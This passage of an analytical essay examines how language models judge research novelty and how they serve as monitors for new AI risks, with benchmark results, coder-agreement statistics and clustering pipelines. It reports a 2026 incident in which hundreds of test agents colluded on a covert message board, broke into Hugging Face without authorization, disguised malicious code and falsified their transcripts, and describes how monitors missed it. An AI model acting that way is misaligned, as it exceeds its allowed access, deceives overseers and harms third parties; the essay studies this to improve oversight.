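| GPT-5.1 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 72.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.7 | 72.4 | 76.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 76.6 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.4 | 71.6 | 66.7 |

The models clearly do better than chance at telling these two groups apart. But the standard prompt told them not to credit trivial or incremental contributions, and removing that warning changed which model was best. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 14 points ahead of GPT-5.4 to 3 points behind. A shift in each model's threshold for crediting a contribution would explain this quite well. If the warning made GPT-5.4 reject too many good ideas, removing it would help, while a model whose threshold was already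 about right would become too lenient.

A threshold can't explain the next result as easily, because the models only had to choose the more novel of two ideas. One idea came from a highly rated paper, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the other, given only the research area. One version of the prompt included a sentence saying that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. Deleting that sentence lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%. Sternlicht and colleagues count a tie as an error, so part of the drop may come from ties rather than wrong choices.

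When both ideas came from human-written papers, the same deletion changed GPT-5.4's accuracy by about 7 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 21. Testing the two models only on human-written work would therefore have made GPT-5.4 look like the steadier judge, but it was the less steady one on model-written ideas. This matters because developers of automated research systems often use such judges to evaluate, or even select, the ideas their systems produce.

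The labels are correct only if every model-written idea was less novel than the paper it was paired with, and this is uncertain. A computer science professor judged 30 pairs without knowing which ideas were human-written, including 25 that Claude Opus 4.6 had got wrong according to the labels. The professor chose the human-written idea every time. This is good evidence that the model was wrong in those 25 cases, though it comes from one person. The evidence of instability doesn't depend on the labels, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

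The scores are harder to interpret. The "novel" papers also had high ratings and the others had low ones, so a model could do well by recognising good research in general. Mentioning the reviewers may have helped for the same reason, by leading the models to look for the idea that reviewers would like, which was nearly always the right answer in this test.

### What a literature search adds

Adding a literature search helped some models in these experiments and made no clear difference to others. In some tests where models other than Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the weaker ideas, it made the verdicts significantly worse. Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten cases in which adding related papers had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and found errors in both directions. In one, a model had correctly judged a combination of two concepts to be novel, but after reading separate papers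 on each concept, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". In another, the model had correctly described an idea as a broad combination of known components, then called it novel because none of the retrieved papers contained the whole combination.

In the first case, the model concluded that the whole was familiar because its parts were, which is force-fitting. In the second, it concluded that no match existed because a short search found none. The models that checked citations against databases also inferred too much from a missing record, but in their case the mistake led them to reject genuine papers. The researchers chose these ten cases for their errors, so the cases don't show how common either mistake is.

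Better search didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search and unlimited queries, scored 78 on a set that included model-written ideas, 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6, which used the simpler search and cost a tenth as much. Two specialised systems for checking novelty scored 8 to 29 points below the cheapest ordinary prompt in every comparison.

### Questions that impressed models more than experts

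Sinhahajari and colleagues' 50 pairs also allow a direct comparison between models and experts. For each published paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro reconstructed the research question that the paper had addressed. GPT-5.5 then read the earlier work behind the paper and wrote five questions of its own. The judges compared the paper's question with the best of the five:

| Judge | Found GPT-5.5's question less obvious | Found the paper's question less obvious | Tie |
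|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that model judges see novelty where there is little. The experts' preferences support this, but the design exaggerates the gap. The model judges scored all six questions together, and GPT-5.5 won if any of its five questions beat the paper's one. A judge ranking the six at random would put one of GPT-5.5's questions first 83% of the time, so Gemini's 82% is weak evidence that it prefers model-written questions. A fairer test would give the judges the paper's question and one of GPT-5.5's, chosen at random.

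The experts also objected that many of GPT-5.5's questions were phrased like gaps in the literature but amounted to small changes to one earlier paper. When Gemini was asked specifically how closely each question was tied to its sources, on a scale from 0 to 3, GPT-5.5's questions scored 1.35 and the papers' questions 0.47. So Gemini could detect the weakness when asked about it, but seems to have given it little weight when judging novelty overall. Similarly, some models could classify invented adjectives without applying the rule.

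### Old ideas in new words

People can also mistake old ideas for new ones. A 2024 study by Si and colleagues involved more than 100 language-processing researchers, and its blind reviewers rated model-written research ideas as more novel than experts' ideas. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, suspected that the reviewers had missed earlier sources because nobody had asked them to look. They asked 13 experts to assume that 50 model-written research documents were plagiarised and to search for the originals. When an expert found substantial overlap, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the earlier work's authors to confirm it.

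The source authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. In seven of these, the proposed method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and in the other five it combined large parts of two or three papers. Including the cases where the source authors could not be reached raises the total to 36%. In one match, a showcase example from the 2024 study described a "resonance graph" that corresponded to the "weighted adjacency matrix" in a 2023 paper on measuring models' uncertainty.

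This is convincing evidence that a model can present an old method as new and that expert reviewers can miss it. It is weaker evidence that models do this more than people, because the experts didn't search for the sources of any human-written proposals. Telling the experts to assume plagiarism may also have made them too suspicious. In four cases, the source authors lowered an expert's overlap score by two or more points on a five-point scale, although the 24% already allows for this. The overlap also doesn't show that the model copied, since people often reinvent published methods.

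Later work has responded only indirectly. Sternlicht and colleagues point out that the study looked for plagiarism rather than measuring novelty, and an idea can be unoriginal without matching any particular paper. According to *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026), a follow-up by the team behind the 2024 study found that model-written ideas scored significantly lower than human ones once researchers had carried them out. This casts doubt on the ideas' quality but doesn't show whether they were new.

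Gupta and Pruthi also tested whether software could catch this kind of reuse. They had GPT-4o disguise the methods of 480 published papers as new proposals, then measured how many of the copies two models could detect:

| Information available | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The original paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| A search of academic papers | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Only the model's own memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

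Recognising a match was much easier than finding the original paper. GPT-4o's advantage without search may come from having written the copies itself. Two other tools, the academic search system OpenScholar and the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin, found none of the 36 copies they received. Every proposal in this test was a copy, so the test could not measure false-alarm rates. The models date from 2024, and newer ones with better search would probably find more of the originals.

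### The dispute over a CRISPR-like discovery

Even a perfect search of the literature would miss work that nobody has published. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had found an enzyme system associated with an unusual series of repeats in DNA. Biologists first noticed CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, as a similar pattern. The company described the discovery as autonomous, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Bassi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that about 950 AI agents had searched a large DNA database, and that Anthropic's experts did not know what the system does.

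Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the claim. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) quotes him as calling the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says it didn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

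If Anthropic is right, the Copenhagen work couldn't have reached its agents through either of those routes, and the two groups may have found the same thing independently. That wouldn't be surprising, since many groups can search DNA databases for similar patterns. But this doesn't answer Mestre's point about human guidance. Publishing the full instructions that Anthropic's staff gave the agents would help settle that.

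The enzyme system can be real and absent from every published paper even if Claude was not the first to find it. A model retains nothing from a conversation unless developers train it on the text or give it access to the record, so the safeguards that protect the Copenhagen team's privacy would also have kept Claude from recognising that others had found the system first. Only people who know of the unpublished work can check for this overlap, which is a good reason to ask other groups in the field before announcing that something is new.

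### Judging whether research is good

Judging whether an idea is worth pursuing is a separate skill from judging whether it is new. A researcher might sensibly prefer a careful repetition of earlier work to an original idea that is unlikely to succeed. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures judgement of quality, not novelty, using 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Agreement between researchers was 53% before discussion and 68% afterwards among those who were strongly confident. The benchmark keeps only confident judgements where the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five, which raised the estimated agreement to 77%.

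The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, which is below the human figure and barely distinguishable from guessing. A model that guessed would have about a 4% chance of scoring that well, and among ten such models, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one would. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. General progress has evidently not clearly improved performance on this test, but 92 pairs are too few to rank the models.

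A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough opportunity to think. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 produced little text and had no web search. More time could easily change both figures. The choice of pairs also matters, since Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions.

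## Field evidence: using language models to watch for new AI risks

Besides judging proposals, safety researchers give models the more routine job of reading news stories, chat logs and agent transcripts. There are far too many for people to read, and any of them could contain the first sign of a new kind of harm. Force-fitting is especially damaging here because the resulting statistics look complete even when something new has been counted in an old category.

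The OECD uses automated tools to scan the news for AI incidents and hazards. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor draws on a service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. It then sorts the events by preset criteria such as sector, country, severity and type of harm. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a model to sort reports that people have already collected. AI companies group their chatbots' usage logs to see what people use them for, and researchers use models to read the transcripts of AI agents. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) used a model as a second reviewer when classifying failures described in the research literature and on the software site GitHub.

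Language models are at a particular disadvantage when monitoring AI, because their training text doesn't include the newest systems. For instance, Gemini 3 Pro treated real models as speculative in its reasoning. A language model used as a monitor could just as easily rely on the outdated expectations that led most forecasters to underestimate AI progress.

### One report through an incident database

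MIT's tracker takes its reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection. The database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* gives two reasons for using a model to classify reports: their number could grow dramatically, and a model can re-sort old reports whenever the categories change.

Suppose the tracker receives a report about OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but hundreds of them had planned the break-in together on a shared message board. The tracker uses MIT's categories, which AI Incident Database describes. The labels below are a guess at what a model might choose, not the tracker's actual entry:

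| Question | Options | Plausible label | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who caused it? | Human, AI, other | AI | Hundreds of agents cooperated |
| Was it intentional? | Intentional, unintentional, other | Intentional | OpenAI did not intend it |
| When did it happen? | Before deployment, after deployment, other | Before deployment | One of the two models was already public |
| What kind of risk was it? | 23 domains, such as misinformation and malicious use | Malicious use | No person had a malicious purpose |

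Each label is defensible, but together they describe something close to an ordinary cyberattack. None mentions the cooperation between agents, which was the new part. If the list had a domain for agents acting together, the model could choose that, but that single label would leave out the hacking. The description mentions "other" for the first three questions but not for the kind of risk, where it would be most useful for a new harm. Adding it there would only partly help, since models often pick a wrong label when they could reject them all.

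The combination of labels might still stand out. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Overview* classifies about half of all incidents as intentional but only 2% as happening before deployment. A program that looked for rare combinations could flag this report, though it would not identify what was new about it.

Forcing a report into an old category also does less lasting damage if the database keeps the original text. A model can go back through the old reports and find earlier cases, but only after a person has thought of a suitable category and added it.

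MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers compared the model's labels with experts' consensus on ten incidents. Ten is too few to measure the tracker's accuracy precisely. If the model matched the experts on nine, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. The researchers chose one incident from each of MIT's seven broad categories and three more from the most common ones. This is a sensible way to test the existing categories, but we can learn little from it about incidents that fit none of them.

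### Agreement with human coders

Researchers usually measure agreement between two coders with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p(observed) − p(chance)) / (1 − p(chance))

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose a person and a model each label 90 of 100 reports "familiar" and 10 "new", and they agree on 84. The agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so kappa is only (0.84 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.11. Of the 10 reports each labelled "new", only 2 were the same.

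In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 inspected the work of 12 models on mathematics problems in 11 languages and sorted their failures into types. One type was "compositional collapse", in which a model identifies a necessary detail and then drops or misuses it. Native speakers who judged 179 of the same transcripts agreed almost perfectly with Sonnet on whether the final answer was right (κ = 0.93), but barely more than chance on whether a failure was a compositional collapse (κ = 0.09).

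The category was usable, since a second group of native speakers who judged the same failures agreed fairly well with the first (κ = 0.66) on the cases where both gave a definite answer. Most of Sonnet's low agreement came from its instructions, which were longer and defined the category more broadly. With the instructions that the people had used, Sonnet's agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64. A poor result can therefore reflect a badly written prompt, and anyone running a monitor should check the prompt before attributing the result to the model.

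The order in which the program tested for failure types also affected the results. Half of the failures showed evidence of more than one type, but the program gave each failure only the first label that matched. Depending on the order, the share of failures labelled as collapse ranged from 26% to 76%. An incident database that assigns one label per report could have the same problem, so an apparent rise in cyberattacks might only reflect a change in the order of the labels.

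Beesetty's study also contains a clear case of force-fitting. The Bengali and Chinese translations of two related problems left out a necessary clause, so the reference answers no longer matched the questions. Models that solved the problems as written were therefore marked wrong, and Sonnet recorded many of their answers as reasoning failures. In the set containing these problems, Sonnet found collapse about four times as often as the native speakers did, compared with 1.2 times elsewhere. The real cause, a faulty question, was not on Sonnet's list. Beesetty found it by tracing the disagreements to individual problems.

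Other studies report better agreement. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, agreement on failures started at only 0.3 to 0.4, mainly because of ambiguous cases and differing interpretations. Final agreement between a person and a model was 0.72 for failures from the literature and 0.81 for those from GitHub. These are good results, but the labels came from an existing list of failures. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared model judges with three human annotators on 200 runs by coding agents. The models did well on narrow checks, such as whether an agent had damaged its environment. They struggled to judge whether an agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking its actions through a long log. Detecting a new kind of misbehaviour is more likely to resemble the second task, since each line of the log could look normal on its own.

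### Failure types in multi-agent transcripts

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested this kind of labelling on conversations between agents. They had groups of models debate questions in medicine, finance, coding and other subjects, and collected 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer. They then classified what had gone wrong, using categories such as "premature consensus", in which the agents agree before any of them has checked the answer.

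When the researchers gave models a whole transcript and asked directly for the failure types, the results were too unreliable to use. The models sometimes identified broad types, such as a failure to correct an error, but did especially badly on narrower ones. They had trouble attributing a failure to a particular turn and judging whether a later reply had repaired an earlier mistake.

A more structured procedure worked much better than direct labelling. A small model, GPT-5.4-nano, first summarised each failure and wrote short tags for it, with supporting evidence, and only then matched the tags to categories. Measured against labels that people had agreed on for a random sample of 200 debates, its F1 was 0.91 for broad types and 0.84 for narrow ones. But the procedure differed from direct labelling in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

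These scores also barely measure how well the system detects rare failures. The researchers pooled all the labels before calculating F1, so the common types dominate. One type, in which agents misread a tool's output, occurred in only 14 of the 3,211 debates. A random sample of 200 would contain about one such case, so a system that always missed it would score almost the same as one that caught it. Rare types are also hard to discover. A random sample of 50 debates would have about a 20% chance of including at least one of the 14, and a sample of 500 about a 91% chance.

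The human annotators provided a better test of whether the categories covered everything, because they described in their own words what had gone wrong before seeing the list. The researchers could not match 6.6% of these errors to any narrow type. When a model listed errors in 500 debates that had ended correctly, only 0.6% went unmatched. The debates and procedures differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the model may have matched errors to types too readily.

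### Grouping reports without preset categories

The obvious alternative is to let the categories come from the data. Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in December 2024, did this for conversations with Claude. It was meant to show how people use the chatbot without staff having to read their conversations. In outline:

1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short summary of some aspect of it, such as what the user wanted.
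2. A second model turns each summary into a vector.
3. A standard algorithm, k-means, divides the vectors into groups. It places a chosen number of centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats.
4. A model reads a sample of summaries from each group, along with some from outside it for contrast, and writes a title and description.
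5. A model arranges the groups under broader headings.

Nobody has to list the risks in advance, so an unexpected group can appear, which is an advantage over an incident database with fixed domains. But familiar labels can return at almost every step.

In an invented example, an agent's log shows that it left a note during a security test asking other agents for help. The first summary of the log might read "agent attempts a cybersecurity exercise", which is true but omits the note. Later steps work from the summary, so they can't recover it. If the summary does mention the note, k-means must still assign that summary to a group, because the algorithm can't reject an item that is far from every centre. The summary may end up among hundreds of ordinary security tests. The model that names the group then gets a sample of mostly ordinary cases and will probably call the group "cybersecurity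 testing". To protect privacy, Clio also left out groups with too few users or conversations, so the first few cases of anything new could be missing from its results.

Pitre and colleagues' system has similar steps, with an important improvement. It first matches its tags to six broad categories, leaving weak matches unmapped, and then groups only the unmapped tags, so the unusual cases aren't mixed in with thousands of familiar ones. For each new group, a model can choose an existing label, propose a new one or leave the group unmapped. The system repeats this process and subdivides any narrow category that grows too large.

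The system can still file a new risk under a familiar label. The researchers chose the six broad categories in advance, and a tag that loosely fits one of them may never reach the unmapped pile. When several tags are nearly the same, the system uses the shortest clear one for all of them, which could easily leave out the unusual detail. It keeps the original evidence, so a person who suspects a bad match can look it up.

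Grouping can also make it harder to see how a new risk develops. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts media reports into 14 themes, such as cyberattacks and child safety, and tracks each theme's share of coverage over time. A new risk would at first be a small part of an existing theme, and if that theme's share was falling, the new risk would seem to be declining too.

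### The agents' message board

The Hugging Face break-in shows how a new risk came to people's attention. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied it at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the shared message board, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

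The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability, and many had been given tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They left their messages in an internal store of software packages that they all had access to. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives this history for 2026:

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an early message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders of incident response |
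| 27 June | A security tool flagged network scanning, and staff traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had taken control of the package store | OpenAI took the store offline, restricted access and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it as a customer the next day |
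| 19–20 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the tests, disabled the message boards and connected the activity to Hugging Face |

In this account, it was people who noticed the message boards. In the later cases, they did so after a security tool had raised an alarm about something else. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier signs as ones the company missed or failed to act on. "Failed to act on" fits 27 June better, because staff identified the message board that day and still let the test continue.

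Here an organisation seems to have forced a new development into a familiar pattern. Tests of hacking ability produce network scans, so the June alert may have seemed like a normal by-product. In early July, staff found a compromised package store and treated it as a security flaw, blocking the vulnerable routes and reporting the flaw to the software's developer. These steps were reasonable but addressed only the familiar part of the problem. Agents set up a new message board on 8 July, the day after testing resumed. OpenAI now calls the incident the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization".

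News monitors could not have helped in time. The first public announcement came on 16 July, three days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and seven weeks after OpenAI's internal team saw a message board.

The agents themselves recognised that the board was unusual. Many expressed excitement at finding it, and some described it as unsanctioned or risky. But when Wijk and colleagues had a model search all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person, it found only three to six, and none of them alerted anyone. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, or that they had no way to do it. A model can therefore recognise a new development and still fail as a warning system, because nothing in its task leads it to report what it finds.

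### Using a model to investigate the incident

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and six days on site. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material, using by their estimate about $400,000 of computing credits. They write that they could not have investigated on this scale in the time without the model, but that it was often unreliable. For example, it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts, and its reports often failed to highlight the most important findings.

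One error was that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The model also had a conflict of interest, since about 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of it. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

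Searching for a named category can also miss behaviour that arguably belongs to it. An early search for deception missed cases in which agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. The investigators came across these cases during follow-up work, then searched specifically for tampering and found at least 96 transcripts with clear evidence of it. The model found this behaviour reliably enough for them to count cases only after people had described it more exactly, and even then it missed at least one case the investigators knew about.

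The researchers also had a model develop categories for the messages from their own rough notes, and it produced 56. The classifier that applied these categories could not reliably separate two kinds of cheating, so the researchers merged those two categories. This avoided false precision, but merging categories also makes it harder to see when a new one emerges.

People misread the evidence too. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was an agent's name.

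### Twenty new reports among ten thousand

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when new developments are rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 incident reports describe a new kind of harm. A model flags 80% of these and 5% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kind | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Familiar kind | 499 | 9,481 | 9,980 |

Only 16 of the 515 flagged reports, or 3%, are really new. Checking all 515 at ten minutes each would take about 86 hours, which is still far less work than reading all 10,000. A person reading the flagged reports in random order would reach the first new one after about 30 on average, but might not read it very carefully after so many false alarms.

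Half of the flags would be right only if the false-alarm rate fell from 5% to about 0.16% with no loss of hits. No detector in the classification experiments came close to that combination, even though they had the easier task of rejecting familiar topics that were missing from a list.

The example also assumes that we know both rates, but measuring the hit rate requires new harms that someone has already identified. OpenAI reports that the automatic review system it uses in its products would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. That is encouraging, but the company ran this check on transcripts from the incident, which can't show how many ordinary runs the system would also flag. Flagging a dangerous action is also easier than recognising that hundreds of agents are working together.

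### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Having the model describe a report in its own words before it sees any labels is promising. Pitre and colleagues' procedure did this and clearly beat direct labelling. Human annotators' free descriptions also revealed errors that the finished list didn't cover. It is still unclear how much of the model's improvement came from the description itself, rather than from the quoted evidence or the option to leave a tag unmapped. This could be tested easily by running the same procedure with the labels visible from the start. Meanwhile, adding the description step takes little effort and leaves a record that people can re-sort later.

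Recording each source's date and origin helps with the narrower problem of working out which report came first and whether five articles are independent or all repeat one announcement. It would also have made it easier to connect OpenAI's signals from May, June and July. The earlier experiments give some reason to expect models to use dates well, since GPT-5.2 mostly withheld judgement until the dated evidence was sufficient. But Gemini treated a correct date as a sign that it was being tested, and a date can't show that an event belongs to a new category.

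Using several models could reduce false alarms. In the example above, suppose a second model has the same hit and false-alarm rates, and a report is flagged only when both models flag it. If their errors are independent, false alarms would fall from 499 to about 25, while the expected number of new reports found would fall only from 16 to about 13. About a third of the flags would then be correct.

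Unfortunately, the errors are unlikely to be independent. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, showed models sets of true social-media posts arranged to suggest a rumour that the posts didn't support. Twelve of the fourteen models accepted the rumour more than 65% of the time. Taking a majority vote over five runs, or having another model review the five reports, still left acceptance above 50%. The five reports came from repeated runs of one model, and models from different developers might share fewer mistakes. But in Beesetty's results, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with Sonnet about collapse on the same failures more than the native speakers did (κ = 0.35 against 0.09), so agreement between two models can be a poor guide to whether people would agree.

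Disagreement between models and people is more useful because it shows where to look, which is how Beesetty found the faulty translations. This supports sending human reviewers the reports that a model left unmapped, that matched several categories equally well, or that different coders labelled differently. If the 16 new reports in the example resemble each other and the 499 false alarms are a mixture, grouping similar reports first may help a reviewer notice the new ones much sooner. Grouping won't help if each of the 16 describes a different new harm.

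I think human review is the best supported of the four remedies for finding something nobody has named, but the message-board case shows its main weakness. OpenAI's staff noticed the poor fit twice before the attack, but the test kept running. According to CyberScoop, the company will now alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and automatically pause the work if nobody resolves it. That addresses the failure of 27 June, unless staff resolve the next alert by deciding that it is normal for a hacking test.

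The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. A log would be most valuable for events that seem harmless when they happen. For example, the message in May that started the first board was a request for a missing file, which would not have fit a category in any list of AI risks.
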